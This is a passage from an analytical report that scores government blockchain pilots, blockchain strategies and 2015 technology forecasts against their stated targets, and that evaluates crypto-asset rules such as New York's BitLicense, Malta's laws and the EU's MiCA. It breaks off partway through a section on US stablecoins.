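The projects differ most clearly in whether anybody needed shared control. Groningen decided who qualified for a voucher and paid for it, so the city did not need to protect the record from another organisation. In Sweden, several organisations needed to see the same information, but they all relied on Lantmäteriet to confirm who owned the land. Lantmäteriet could have run a shared database for them, although Lindman and colleagues suspect that the other parties would not have wanted one organisation to control the marketplace. Only Estonia had a strong reason to put part of the record outside the control of the people who kept it.

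The law affected these projects differently depending on what the blockchain was supposed to replace. Sweden's system needed digital signatures to replace the signed paper that the law required. Georgia kept the legal title in the agency's database, and the blockchain entry had no legal effect on ownership, so the project could go ahead without a change in property law. But a record with no legal role is also easy to stop keeping, because a sale is valid without it. This may be why it is hard to tell from outside whether Georgia's original system is still running.

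The law prevented Sweden's employment service from telling an insurer directly that somebody was registered as unemployed, so claimants had to visit an office every month for a paper certificate. To get round this, the service ran a project with the insurance company Axa that put a digital certificate on the claimant's phone, and the claimant chose whether to share it. About 1,000 people had installed the app by 2020. As with Karnataka's certificates, the service could do the same without blockchain by signing an ordinary digital file and letting the claimant send it, although Lindman and colleagues consider blockchain vital because people control who sees the document.

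Sweden's land trial also depended on many organisations joining at once. A bank gains little from a shared system if the estate agent and the other bank still use paper. University certificates avoid part of this problem. In a Maltese project that began in 2017, a university could issue a digital certificate and store its hash on Bitcoin's blockchain without waiting for any other university. But a graduate benefits only if employers accept the certificate, and universities with working paper systems had little reason to spend more.

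Karnataka attracted users by requiring students to set up accounts and submit documents to receive scholarships. By March 2020 the state had used the documents in paying out $260 million. More than 4,500 institutions had received training. However, the scholarships would have brought students to an ordinary website without a blockchain just as well.

Dependence on one company is a less reliable warning sign. It helped to end the Tel Aviv currency, because the city had no project once Colu changed its plans. Georgia adopted blockchain because a particular company was in the country and had a powerful politician's support, which is a poor reason to choose a technology. Yet Estonia has relied on Guardtime for years. The difference may be that Estonia had identified the threat first and its agencies could decide how much of the system to use.

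There is less evidence that projects ended because their grants ran out. None of the six is known to have closed for that reason, although Tel Aviv's is the nearest case because its funding was tied to a falling crypto-asset. The Indian developers Murali interviewed could not continue after a demonstration unless a department paid them. A grant can pay for a demonstration even if no agency has agreed to pay for the service afterwards, so projects probably ended this way more often than the best-known cases suggest.

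In 2019 the Joint Research Centre found that blockchain projects were bringing governments incremental rather than fundamental changes, and that the main barrier was the clash with existing laws and organisations. It advised governments to build new processes and institutions around blockchain, because fitting the technology to old systems would not realise its potential. The projects in Georgia and Estonia lasted by leaving the old system in place and adding something small to it, which went against this advice. Sweden's trial was closer to the advice, and it ran into the barrier the Centre had identified. None of these six histories includes a thorough redesign that worked, though a government could still argue that only such a redesign would bring large benefits.

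### The OECD's success and failure factors

Lindman and colleagues drew on interviews, earlier research and their own cases to list five factors associated with success: a clear benefit, suitable technology, good management of the organisations involved, attention to users, and room to experiment. They associate three others with failure: trying to disrupt an existing service, a design that cannot grow, and legal uncertainty. They call their evidence early and often anecdotal, and say the list will need checking against a larger number of well-documented projects.

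The failure factors fit the histories reasonably well. Sweden's trial and Tel Aviv's currency were both ambitious and faced unsettled law. The small additions in Georgia and Estonia survived, which is consistent with the point about disruption. But ambitious projects tend to need more partners and more changes in the law, so it is difficult to say which of these caused the failures.

The success factors are less informative about blockchain, because a clear benefit, attentive designers and cooperative partners would help a government build almost any computer system. Lindman and colleagues use Groningen to illustrate both the clear benefit and the value of experimenting, but the city stopped using blockchain even though the service did well. Their factors may help to predict whether a service will find users, but they are not reasons to expect blockchain to last.

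Suitable technology is the only factor here that concerns blockchain directly. Lindman and colleagues cite the research firm Gartner, which suggests that 90 per cent of blockchain projects began from fear of missing out, did not need blockchain, or produced something unsuited to the organisation's existing systems. Because that figure combines three faults, it does not give the share of projects that chose the wrong technology. Suitability is also often easier to judge once a project's outcome is known. If assessors call the technology suitable because the project lasted, suitability cannot explain why it lasted.

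A proper test would examine failed projects as closely as successful ones. If eight of ten surviving projects had consulted their users, but so had eight of ten closed projects, those figures would be no evidence that consultation helped projects survive. Lindman and colleagues came across hundreds of inactive projects and thought a sample of them would be worth studying, but this was outside the scope of their paper. The factors on the list are therefore sensible hypotheses, and nobody can yet say how much each one changes a project's chances.

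### Why some countries started more projects

A later study compared 21 European countries more systematically, using 165 reported cases from the European Commission's observatory. It examined which national conditions went with a high number of blockchain projects per person. The conditions were the supervision of crypto-asset firms, general digital readiness, the size of the local blockchain community, national research budgets and EU funding for blockchain projects.

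They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions instead of estimating the separate effect of each one. Every country gets a score between 0 and 1 for each condition and for the outcome. To see whether a condition is necessary for the outcome, the researcher calculates its consistency:

consistency = sum of the smaller of each country's two scores / sum of the outcome scores

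For example, suppose three countries score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for the number of projects, which is the outcome, and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.8 for clear rules. The smaller of each country's two scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6. The outcome scores add up to 1.7, so the consistency is 1.6 / 1.7, or 0.94. Values close to 1 mean that countries with many projects nearly always have clear rules. The third country has clear rules but few projects, and this does not lower the result. A condition that almost every country meets will therefore look necessary whether or not it affects the outcome.

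In the comparison, clear rules reached the usual threshold of 0.9. Neither EU funding (0.70) nor national research budgets (0.88) reached it alone, but having at least one of the two scored 0.95. EU funding and clear rules appeared together in eight of the nine most consistent combinations. Denmark had many projects without much EU funding, so there were other routes. The Netherlands also had many projects but did not fit any of the strongest combinations.

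The link with money is plausible, but it partly reflects how the study measured EU funding, which was to add up the grants to blockchain projects in each country. If a grant pays for a public-sector pilot that then enters the case list, it raises both the funding figure and the project count. The link with rules is harder to interpret. The study measured whether countries licensed and inspected crypto-asset firms, which has little direct bearing on whether a town can issue digital vouchers. Countries interested in blockchain may simply have regulated these firms more and also started more projects. The study did not claim that either link was causal.

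They counted reported projects without assessing whether the projects worked, and described the count as a sign of a country's capacity to engage in blockchain innovation. A country that started ten pilots and closed them all could score ten times as high as a country of the same size with one useful service. Of Groningen's six pilots, only the vouchers gained many users, but if all six had been listed, they would have added six times as much to the Dutch figure as the vouchers alone.

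## Scoring the strategies and forecasts against their own dates

Few governments said in advance what a blockchain pilot had to achieve, so outsiders have had to choose a test afterwards. A strategy with a numerical target and a deadline avoids this problem. But of seven prominent blockchain plans from 2016 to 2020, only two stated what share of government business would move to a blockchain, and neither government has published a figure showing that it reached its target.

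The same method works on forecasts. In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked technology executives and experts when they expected various advances to arrive. The survey covered both blockchain and AI, so the answers show whether people in the industry could tell in advance which would matter more.

### How to score a dated claim

An assessor should write down four things before looking at the outcome:

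1. the claim, in its original words
2. the date by which it should come true
3. the measure, including the total if the claim is about a share
4. who will report the result, and whether anybody else can check it

The assessor then marks the claim as met, missed or impossible to judge. Suppose a city promises in 2020 that half of drivers will pay their parking fines online by the end of 2023. The measure is the share of fine payments made online in, say, December 2023. The city's finance office reports the result, and an auditor can check it. If the figure is 46 per cent, the city narrowly missed its target. If the city publishes nothing, the claim is impossible to judge unless other evidence settles it.

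The original wording matters because governments often soften targets later. If the city narrows its target to half of "eligible" fines, the assessor should still score the first version and record the change separately. Otherwise the city could meet the target by deciding that fines paid by post were not eligible.

Officials who reach a well-publicised target usually announce it, so a missing result is some evidence, though not proof, that the government missed its target. An assessor can mark such a target as impossible to judge and add separately that the government probably missed it, so that a reader can accept the first statement and dispute the second.

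### Dubai's target for 2020

Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, launched the city's blockchain strategy on 5 October 2016. Gulf News's *Dubai launches blockchain strategy to become paperless by 2020* put the target at 100 per cent of government transactions. The change would cut almost 100 million paper transactions and save 25 million work hours a year. GovInsider's *Dubai to move all government documents onto Blockchain* gave the same date and the same saving in hours.

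The city's own version was narrower. Smart Dubai's *Dubai Blockchain Strategy 2020*, a set of slides from the agency in charge, quotes the crown prince as saying that Dubai would be the first city to conduct "applicable" government transactions on blockchain by 2020. Smart Dubai did not list those transactions in the slides or say how many there were, so nobody outside the agency can calculate what share was conducted on blockchain. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2020" could mean the first day of the year or the last.

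In January 2020, Smart Dubai reported 24 use cases in "ongoing implementation" across eight sectors, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Smart Dubai Announces Achievements of Dubai Blockchain Strategy 2020*. The slides, however, mark 15 of the 24 as fully implemented and nine as under way. The 15 include a crypto-asset exchange, digital wallets for two hotels and a platform for buying shares in property, none of which is a government transaction. The more relevant ones include verifying property titles and licensing healthcare workers.

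By a rough calculation, the 24 use cases fell far short of 100 per cent. Dubai's government bodies offered more than 1,800 digital services by late 2021. Even if all 24 use cases had been public services, they would have had to cover an average of more than 75 digital services each to reach them all. One use case can support many services, as a system for settling payments might, but some, such as a hotel wallet, don't support any.

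In the January 2020 announcement, Smart Dubai did not report what share of transactions ran on blockchain. It reported that the city had over 100 blockchain businesses, that its blockchain market had grown by 24 per cent in 2018 against a world average of 19 per cent, and that about 10,000 people had attended its 2019 summit. It also claimed that applications to its start-up competition had grown ten-fold, but the reported rise from 100 to just over 700 is about seven-fold.

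These figures are relevant because the strategy also aimed to create an industry and make Dubai a leader in the field. A defender could argue that the 100 per cent target was meant to motivate officials and attract companies, and that it did both. If so, the target was never a serious forecast of how much government work needed a blockchain, and officials elsewhere who read it as one would have been misled.

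Dubai has reported on a target when the news was good. In December 2021 it declared that a separate strategy, launched in 2018 to end the use of paper, had succeeded. The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed: Dubai has become the world's first paperless government* reports that all 45 government bodies took part, saving 336 million sheets of paper, 1.3 billion dirhams (about $350 million) and 14 million hours of work. The announcement does not mention blockchain, although going paperless was the main benefit that officials had promised from it in 2016. The hours saved over the whole campaign were also little more than half of what the blockchain strategy was supposed to save every year.

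Dubai therefore missed the target as the press reported it at the launch. The "applicable" version is impossible to judge, but the city probably missed that too, unless "applicable" covered only a small part of the government's work.

The strategy did produce some results. Smart Dubai set up a shared platform with IBM so that each department would not have to build its own, and published a manual on using blockchain. The city's economic department ran a shared register of business licences. *Blockchain for Governments*, a 2022 case study of that register, reports cost savings of around 85 per cent, but attributes them to the department's use of a hosted, pay-as-you-go service, which meant it did not have to build infrastructure or hire specialists. An ordinary hosted database could offer the same saving. The register also had few participants, and much of its data went unused.

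Dubai has not dropped the strategy. When its customs authority launched a blockchain platform in July 2024, the authority's chairman described the platform as part of the same plan, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Customs launches blockchain platform*. The target is best recorded as missed and the strategy as continuing, at least in name.

### The UAE's target of 50 per cent

The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, launched its own strategy in April 2018, aiming to move 50 per cent of government transactions to a blockchain by 2021. Gulf News' *Mohammad Bin Rashid launches the Emirates Blockchain Strategy 2021* lists the expected savings as 11 billion dirhams, 398 million printed documents and 77 million work hours a year.

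This is a better target than Dubai's because it has a date and a number, and it seems clear which transactions the number covers. OpenGov Asia reported that the 50 per cent referred to transactions at the federal level, which excludes those of the individual emirates. But Zawya's *Smart Dubai is developing 30 blockchain projects*, summarising a report by the consultancy PwC, already described the aim differently, as 50 per cent of "applicable" transactions.

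Even the original wording is ambiguous about how to measure the 50 per cent. If every transaction counts equally, a government could reach it by moving only one very busy service, such as small payments. It is also unclear what counts as being on a blockchain. A government that stored only hashes there, as Georgia's land registry did, could cover every entry in its busiest databases and pass 50 per cent within weeks without the public noticing any difference.

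No result seems to have appeared. The UAE Government's *Emirates Blockchain Strategy 2021*, a web page dated December 2024, still says the strategy "aims" to reach 50 per cent by 2021. In June 2025 the UAE Government repeated the target in an overview of its blockchain work, and described a system for tracking vehicle histories as "expected to be completed by 2020". The UAE Government's *Dubai Blockchain Strategy*, dated July 2026, says the city will be fully powered by blockchain by 2020. Perhaps nobody maintains these pages properly, but a government that had met its targets would have had a reason to correct them.

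Later announcements also suggest that the UAE had not moved half of its federal transactions to a blockchain by 2021. In October 2025 Dubai held a first trial of paying a government fee with digital assets, which the Dubai Media Office's *DOF, DLD conduct initial implementation involving settlement of digital assets* describes as a new milestone. A month later the finance ministry made the country's first government payment in the Digital Dirham, which the central bank was still piloting, according to maktoum.ae's *Ministry of Finance and Dubai Finance conduct first government transaction* (2025). This evidence is weak, though, because a government could record its transactions on a blockchain and still take payment in ordinary money.

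The 50 per cent target is impossible to judge from published figures, and the government probably missed it.

In April 2026 Dubai's crown prince set a new deadline, telling government bodies to put all their services for individuals and businesses on one digital platform within a year. The Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai government entities* presents this as part of a city run through data and AI. Anyone who wants to score the target in April 2027 should find out now how many services there are.

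### Five plans without a target for use

The other five plans contained no figure for future blockchain use. Most included requests for action or dates for the government's own next steps.

**United Kingdom, 2016.** The report by Mark Walport, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, set no target for adoption. *Distributed ledgers* (Walport, 2016), a blog post for civil servants, described the technology as low-cost and easy to expand, both testable claims. According to the legal news service Out-Law, Walport also wanted trials to be coordinated, reported and assessed like clinical trials. This was probably the most useful idea in any of the seven plans. If governments had registered each trial at the start and published its result, we would know how many pilots had ended.

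The report did prompt some interest. UKAuthority's *Distributed ledgers will not replace governments* reports that nearly two years later, the land registry for England and Wales suggested in its five-year plan that lenders and conveyancers could share a blockchain-based register. The welfare department looked at the technology for pension payments. Crowdfund Insider's *Critic* quotes the writer David Gerard pointing out that the department had abandoned it once before.

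**Germany, 2019.** The federal government adopted a strategy with 44 measures, including pilots, studies and legal changes. Some had dates, such as a deadline for proposing a bill. An assessor could mark those as met or missed, but meeting a deadline doesn't show that the bill was needed. The strategy's clearest legacy is a law allowing electronic securities, which took effect in June 2021. Its work on digital identity went less well. In September 2021 the government released ID Wallet, an app that used a blockchain to help verify a digital driving licence, and withdrew it within days after security researchers found weaknesses.

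Australia's 2020 National Blockchain Roadmap set out 12 steps to 2025, mostly committees, working groups and studies of possible uses such as tracing wine exports and checking university qualifications. The government later funded two pilots, for tracing critical minerals and handling the duty on spirits. An assessor could check whether the committees met, but not whether Australia had become the "blockchain-empowered" economy of the roadmap's title.

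Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders on 24 October 2019 that China should speed up its development of blockchain, but his speech set no target. In April 2020, state-backed organisations opened the Blockchain-based Service Network, a national platform for blockchain applications, for commercial use. In 2021, two government bodies set a goal of having three to five internationally competitive blockchain companies by 2025. This goal has a number and a date, but whether it has been met depends on who decides which companies are competitive, and it concerns the industry rather than public services.

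**The European partnership, 2018.** The partners set dates only for preparing their cross-border services. The Danish Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs' *Cooperation on a European Blockchain Partnership* (2018), which Denmark signed, committed the signatories to identify a first set of suitable services by September 2018 and to help prepare technical specifications by the end of that year. They also intended to launch the first cross-border "actions" by the end of 2019. The 2019 date can't be scored because an action could be anything from a call for bids to a working service.

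The European network has survived but developed slowly. Stanford Law School's *European Blockchain Partnership* records a plan to deploy nodes, the computers that hold copies of the shared record, across Europe in 2020. The European Commission's *European blockchain services infrastructure* describes plans for three more uses after mid-2021, including asylum procedures and finance for small firms, although the network was not yet in full production. It was still in its pilot stage in June 2024, according to Biometric Update's *EU's blockchain moves under new consortium*.

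A consortium of member states has since taken over. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026) records that the handover was complete by the end of March 2026 and that the production phase was due to begin the next quarter. The objective was now "to move from pilots to actual implementation". Eleven countries belong to the consortium, down from 29 countries and the Commission in the earlier partnership. EBSI, the network's own website, lists 20 nodes in production and the business launch as upcoming. The node count shows that the network is running, but not whether any students or customs officers rely on it.

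| Plan | Dated target for use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2016 | None | Impossible to judge |
| Dubai, 2016 | 100% of transactions by 2020, or all "applicable" ones | Missed in the first version, impossible to judge in the second |
| UAE, 2018 | 50% of transactions by 2021 | No published result, probably missed |
| European partnership, 2018 | None, only dates for preparation | Network running, business launch still to come |
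| Germany, 2019 | None, only dates for government steps | Some steps complete |
| China, 2019 | None, only a later goal for the industry | Impossible to judge |
| Australia, 2020 | None | Impossible to judge |

None of the seven met a dated target, but only two could have, so the result is a weak basis for a base rate. The seven are also among the best-known plans, and a government that wants attention has a reason to promise more than it expects to deliver. A less prominent town hall that promised to move one register by a certain date may have done better.

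The lack of targets shows that most of these governments were preparing for a technology they thought would be important, without knowing what they would do with it. A government that expected to need blockchain for a particular job could have named the job and estimated how many people would use the service. Paying for such preparation can be reasonable, but a plan of this kind is poor evidence that the technology will matter.

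### The World Economic Forum's survey

The strategies came from governments that had already decided to promote blockchain. The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) covers a wider set of expectations. In March 2015 a Forum council on the future of software launched a survey of executives and experts in information and communications technology, and received 816 responses. Respondents were asked when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur, specific events such as the first 3D-printed car in production. They chose a date range, from "it has already happened" to more than 20 years away, or answered "never".

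On the two blockchain items, 73.1 per cent of respondents expected a government to have collected tax through a blockchain for the first time by 2025, and 57.9 per cent expected 10 per cent of world gross domestic product (GDP) to be stored on the technology by then. On AI, 75.4 per cent expected it to perform 30 per cent of corporate audits by the same date.

These percentages show what share of respondents expected an outcome, not how confident each of them was. If 73 per cent of a panel thinks something is slightly more likely than not, the panel as a whole is much less than 73 per cent sure.

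Whether the tax forecast came true depends on what "via a blockchain" means. In November 2018 Ohio began to let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin, which a payment company converted to dollars before the state received the money. The scheme fulfilled the forecast seven years early on a loose reading, though Ohio suspended it the following year. But the Forum also described taxes built into the blockchain, such as a small charge on every transaction, and no government is known to have introduced one by 2025. Guangdong's invoicing system does not count because it registers invoices but does not collect the tax. Dubai's 2025 trial does not count because it involved a fee rather than a tax.

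**World GDP.** This item is badly worded, because GDP is the value of what the world produces in a year and cannot be stored. The Forum's baseline compared the total value of bitcoin with world GDP. It put bitcoin at about $20 billion, or 0.025 per cent of $80 trillion, although at mid-2015 prices bitcoin was worth less than $5 billion. By the same method, 10 per cent of world GDP in 2025 would have been about $11.7 trillion. All crypto-assets together peaked that year at a little over $4 trillion, less than 4 per cent of world GDP. The panel's majority was wrong, but crypto-assets still grew enormously, and it would also have been wrong to dismiss them in 2015 as too small to need any rules.

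The Forum forecast that AI would perform 30 per cent of corporate audits by 2025, but it did not say how much of an audit the AI had to do, so the forecast can't be judged without first choosing a definition. If "perform" means taking responsibility for the whole audit, the forecast was wrong, because a human auditor still had to sign the opinion. If it means doing part of the work, such as reading contracts or picking out unusual payments, the forecast may well have come true, since the largest firms had built AI into their audit software.

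All three forecasts fail on a strict reading. On a loose reading, the tax forecast passes and the audit forecast probably does too. An analyst could therefore make AI look more successful than blockchain by reading the audit forecast loosely and the tax forecast strictly, or get the opposite result by doing the reverse. To prevent this, the assessor has to fix the definition before looking at the outcome and apply the same standard to both technologies.

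### What the average dates left out

The Forum also published an average year for each tipping point, such as 2027 for the GDP item. These averages exclude everyone who answered "never", so they reflect only the people who thought the event would happen. Readers could easily mistake them for the view of the whole panel.

The Forum explained this choice in an appendix. It had considered counting "never" as an arbitrary number, such as 50 years, but thought this less sound. The calculation is still worth doing, to see which dates depend on the omission:

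average delay for everyone = (share who gave a date × their average delay) + (share who answered "never" × 50 years)

For the GDP item, 20.4 per cent answered "never" and the others expected a wait of 12 years on average. Counting "never" as 50 years raises the average to 19.8 years (0.796 × 12 + 0.204 × 50), which moves the date from 2027 to about 2035.

| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Answered "never" | Published average | Average with "never" as 50 years |
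|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government collects tax by blockchain | 73.1% | 12.3% | 2023 | 2028 |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchain | 57.9% | 20.4% | 2027 | 2035 |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 75.4% | 5.1% | 2025 | 2027 |
| An AI machine sits on a company board | 45.2% | 30.5% | 2026 | 2038 |
| 10% of cars on US roads are driverless | 78.2% | 1.0% | 2026 | 2026 |

The dates in the last column are no more accurate as forecasts than the published averages, and they depend on the number used for "never". They do show that the published averages made the most disputed items look much like the others. An AI director and a fleet of driverless cars both have a published average of 2026, although nearly a third of the panel said the director would never happen and almost nobody said that about the cars.

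A median would have avoided the problem of giving "never" a number. It is the date by which half of all respondents expect the event, and "never" counts as later than any date. For the GDP item, 57.9 per cent chose 2025 or earlier, so the median is no later than 2025. The published average is later because some people gave very distant dates. The typical respondent was more optimistic about blockchain than that average suggests, though a large minority thought the event would never happen.

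### Confidence in blockchain and in AI

The panel was about equally confident about the two technologies. On average, 65.5 per cent expected each of the two blockchain events by 2025, compared with 66.3 per cent for the three events in the table that involve AI. The survey therefore gave almost no basis for deciding which technology deserved more attention from government.

This comparison is rough because it rests on five items of very different difficulty. One odd case is enough to produce a "first", whereas 10 per cent of all cars means tens of millions of vehicles. Some of the "firsts" hardly needed forecasting. In 2014, a year before the survey, a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it was giving an algorithm a seat on its board, although the law did not recognise it as a director. A fair test would ask about the same kind of event for each technology, such as the share of large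 companies that would use it every week.

The panel was also optimistic about technology in general. By 2025, 91.2 per cent expected one person in ten to be wearing clothes connected to the internet, and 78.8 per cent expected nine in ten people to have regular internet access, when the actual figure was about three in four. The respondents worked in the industry, and the council's chair ran a software trade association, so they were well informed but also had reasons to expect their products to succeed. Their high confidence is weak evidence for any one technology, because they were confident about nearly all of them.

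Driverless cars are the clearest miss among the AI items. Just 1 per cent of the panel answered "never", the lowest share for any of the 21 items, yet by 2025 US roads had only a few thousand driverless cars. Someone who scored the panel on that item alone could have concluded that AI was as overrated as blockchain.

That conclusion would have been wrong, because the Forum's list left out the biggest advances in AI. The Forum did not ask when a computer would hold a useful conversation on almost any subject, write working software from a description, produce a realistic picture on request or predict the structure of a protein. Its AI items were mostly about machines taking over existing roles, such as driver, auditor or company director. Its evidence was also a poor guide. The Forum quoted an article claiming that IBM's Watson system diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90 per cent of the time,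 against 50 per cent for humans. Watson never became a standard tool for cancer diagnosis, and IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022.

Based on the survey, the Forum nevertheless urged governments to adapt quickly, for example by using blockchain to create new kinds of tax. A finance ministry that followed this advice would have prepared for a tax that no government is known to have introduced. None of the 21 items would have prompted an education ministry to ask what schools should do once a computer could write a pupil's essay.

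## Judging the rules for crypto-assets and the central-bank projects

None of seven prominent rules for crypto-assets that governments and international bodies wrote or proposed between 2015 and 2020 has simply lapsed, whereas perhaps three-quarters of the blockchain pilots ended. This comparison makes the rules look better than they are, because a law stays in force until a legislature repeals it, while a pilot stops unless somebody keeps paying for it. In 2017, for example, Arizona passed a law confirming that signatures and contracts recorded on a blockchain are valid. The law is still in force, although federal law had recognised electronic signatures since 2000 and few people would notice if Arizona repealed it.

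A fairer score also includes whether the activity survived, how many firms used the rule, and whether the rule prevented or missed a known harm. The last is the hardest to judge because it requires guessing what would have happened without the rule.

### New York's BitLicense

New York introduced the BitLicense in 2015 with a specific harm in mind. In February 2014 Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that handled much of the world's bitcoin trading, had collapsed with about 850,000 of its own and its customers' bitcoins missing. *New York BitLicense Regulations Virtually Certain to Significantly Impact Transactions*, a summary by the law firm Katten, lists the exemptions, which include merchants and consumers who use virtual currency only to buy, sell or invest. A café can therefore accept bitcoin without the licence that an exchange needs to hold its customers' bitcoin.

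After nearly three years, only four companies had a licence. Erik Voorhees, who had pulled his exchange out of New York because of the rule, called it "an absolute failure" (Fortune, 2018). A fifth company received a licence two days after he spoke. In a second article that day, Fortune (2018) calculated that at this rate the department would not get through its estimated 15 pending applicants until 2027.

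Licensing then sped up. CoinDesk's *BitLicense Recipients* lists five more licences in the six months to mid-November 2018, as many as in the previous three years. One went to Coinsource, an operator of bitcoin ATMs that had applied in the summer of 2015. About five years after the rule began, 25 firms had approval, including six trust companies. In 2020 the department proposed a conditional licence to make entry easier, which Steptoe's *New York Publishes New Guidance and Proposed Changes to BitLicense* counts among the most significant changes since 2015. The number of licensees was still growing in 2025, according to Cooley's *Leadership Change at NYDFS* (2025).

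The evidence on harm is mixed. Adrienne Harris, then head of the department, pointed out that FTX, Voyager and Celsius, three crypto firms that collapsed in 2022, had failed New York's test and could not do business there (*New York Finance Watchdog Harris Says State's BitLicense Is Still a Global Standard* (2025)). But Genesis received the fifth licence, and its sister company borrowed crypto-assets from the public through a savings product run by Gemini, a New York trust company. The sister company stopped withdrawals in November 2022, and at least 29,000 New Yorkers lost access to their savings. Most customers got their assets back in 2024, the year Genesis surrendered its licence.

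Supervision after licensing was uneven too. The state comptroller audited the programme for the five years to July 2023. Blockworks' *New York comptroller says the financial regulator 'needs to do more'* reports that licensees' cybersecurity did not comply with the rules, and that the department failed to hand over financial statements for the eight licensees in the audit. But the department did order Paxos, another New York trust company, to stop issuing a crypto-asset called Binance USD, and reached a $48.5 million settlement in 2025. Aganga-Williams (2026), in *Financial Crime 2026*, cites this as an example of the department using its powers to supervise companies on a continuing basis as well as to decide who may enter the market.

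### Malta's three laws

Malta's parliament passed three blockchain laws in July 2018. They are useful to compare because the same government wrote them at the same time. The Virtual Financial Assets Act required exchanges, brokers and firms that store crypto-assets to get a licence. The other two laws dealt with the technology. One created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, and the other allowed it to certify blockchain systems.

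Certification was voluntary and worked roughly as follows:

1. The owner of a system described what it was supposed to do.
2. An auditor approved by the authority checked that the system did this.
3. The owner appointed a technical administrator who could step in if something went wrong, and kept a log that investigators could inspect.
4. The authority issued a certificate if it was satisfied.

The authority has issued very few certificates, though the exact number is hard to establish. No firm needed one to do business, and a certificate could not show what mattered most to an exchange's customers, whether the company would give their money back. Programmers also change software often, so a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. Bitcoin, the best-known system, has no owner who could apply for one. The authority has survived by taking on other technologies, including AI.

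The licensing law affected many more firms, though it did not attract all of them. Binance, now the largest crypto exchange in the world, announced in March 2018 that it was moving to Malta, but in February 2020 the Maltese regulator said publicly that Binance had no authorisation there. An EU regulation now covers most of what the licensing law did. MEXC (2026), itself a crypto exchange, counted 204 firms on the EU register in May 2026. Malta had authorised 13 of them, or 6 per cent, although it has only about 0.1 per cent of the EU's population. The 2018 law probably helped, but so did low taxes and the use of English.

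### Wyoming's banks and Liechtenstein's tokens

In 2019 Wyoming created a charter for banks that would hold crypto-assets as well as dollars. These banks may not lend out their customers' dollar deposits and must keep liquid assets worth at least as much as the deposits. The exchange Kraken received the first charter in September 2020, and three other companies had one by the end of 2021.

A bank is of limited use without an account at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because banks pay one another through these accounts. Custodia, the second company with a charter, applied for an account in October 2020. The Federal Reserve refused in January 2023, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in October 2025. Kraken's bank obtained a limited account in March 2026, more than five years after receiving its charter. Wyoming's law was clear and stayed in force, but the Federal Reserve controlled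 the accounts that the banks needed.

Liechtenstein's token law took effect in January 2020. It treats a token as a container that can hold any right, such as a claim on a company or ownership of a painting, and transferring the token also transfers the right. Because no blockchain can check whether a painting exists, the law provides for a "physical validator", a registered firm that takes responsibility for the link between object and token.

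The law also required several kinds of crypto-asset firms to register with the financial regulator, and few have done so. Liechtenstein applies EU financial law, so EU rules took over much of this supervision in 2025. The provisions on what a token legally represents remain in force because the EU has no equivalent.

### The 2019 standards against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets anti-money-laundering standards that national governments then write into law. In June 2019 it told countries to license or register any business that exchanges, transfers or stores crypto-assets for others. It also extended to these businesses the "travel rule", under which banks pass on the names of the sender and recipient with a payment.

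Suppose a customer of one exchange sends $3,000 in bitcoin to a customer of another. The blockchain moves the bitcoin without attaching any names, so the first exchange must send the names through a separate channel, and the second must check them against sanctions lists. The standards require this for transfers above $1,000. They work less well if the recipient stores the bitcoin without using a company, because no second exchange can make the check.

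The task force issues no licences, so the nearest measure of use is how many countries comply. Of the 138 countries and territories it had assessed by April 2025, one was fully compliant, 40 were largely compliant, 68 partly compliant and 29 not compliant. After almost six years, 30 per cent were at least largely compliant. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in crypto-assets from the exchange Bybit and quickly moved much of it out of reach. The standards did not prevent this, though they may have made the money harder to spend.

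### The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation

The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020. It sets common rules for issuing and trading crypto-assets that existing financial law did not cover. According to *Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA)*, a page from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, the regulation entered into force in June 2023 and applied in full from December 2024, but countries could let existing firms carry on without a MiCA licence until 1 July 2026.

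As that deadline approached, fewer than one in five of the EU's 1,200 or more registered crypto firms had a licence, according to Euronews' *New EU crypto rules could force hundreds of firms to exit* (2026). The low share could mean the standard was too high, many of the registered firms were barely active, or firms had put off applying. Delay seems to have been part of the reason, since a quarter of the 204 licences in MEXC's count dated from the first five months of 2026.

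The regulation has affected even the largest firm, Binance. *EU watchdogs question Binance over unlicensed European operations* (Euronews, 2026) appeared three months after the deadline. In November, *Binance Francia cierra cuentas tras quedarse sin licencia MiCA* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that Binance's French company, which had no MiCA licence, would close all its accounts on 31 December 2026.

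MiCA came too late for the worst losses. TerraUSD, a stablecoin (a crypto-asset designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar), collapsed in May 2022, and FTX failed that November, while EU lawmakers were still completing the regulation. MiCA also offers less protection than a customer might assume. Issuers must publish a document describing each crypto-asset, but ESMA warns that no authority has reviewed or approved the documents in its register.

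One part of MiCA was based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a currency whose value would follow a basket of national currencies, and European officials feared it could spread to billions of users. MiCA therefore sets strict requirements for a separate category of tokens whose value follows a basket of currencies or other assets. Facebook's partners sold off the project in 2022 without launching it, and by the end of 2025 nobody had been authorised to issue a token in this category. Stablecoins tied to a single currency grew instead, and MiCA also has a category for those.

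### The US stablecoin law

The total value of stablecoins rose from about $5 billion at the start of 2020 to about $300 billion in late 2025. An issuer takes a customer's dollar and gives them a token it promises to exchange back for a dollar, so the main risk is that the issuer won't have the dollar when the customer asks for it. In 2021 a US regulator found that Tether, the largest issuer, had held enough reserves to back its tokens on only 27.6 per cent of the days in a 26-month sample from 2016 to 2018. In March 2023 the second-largest stablecoin, USDC, briefly fell to about 87 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserves was in a bank that had just failed.

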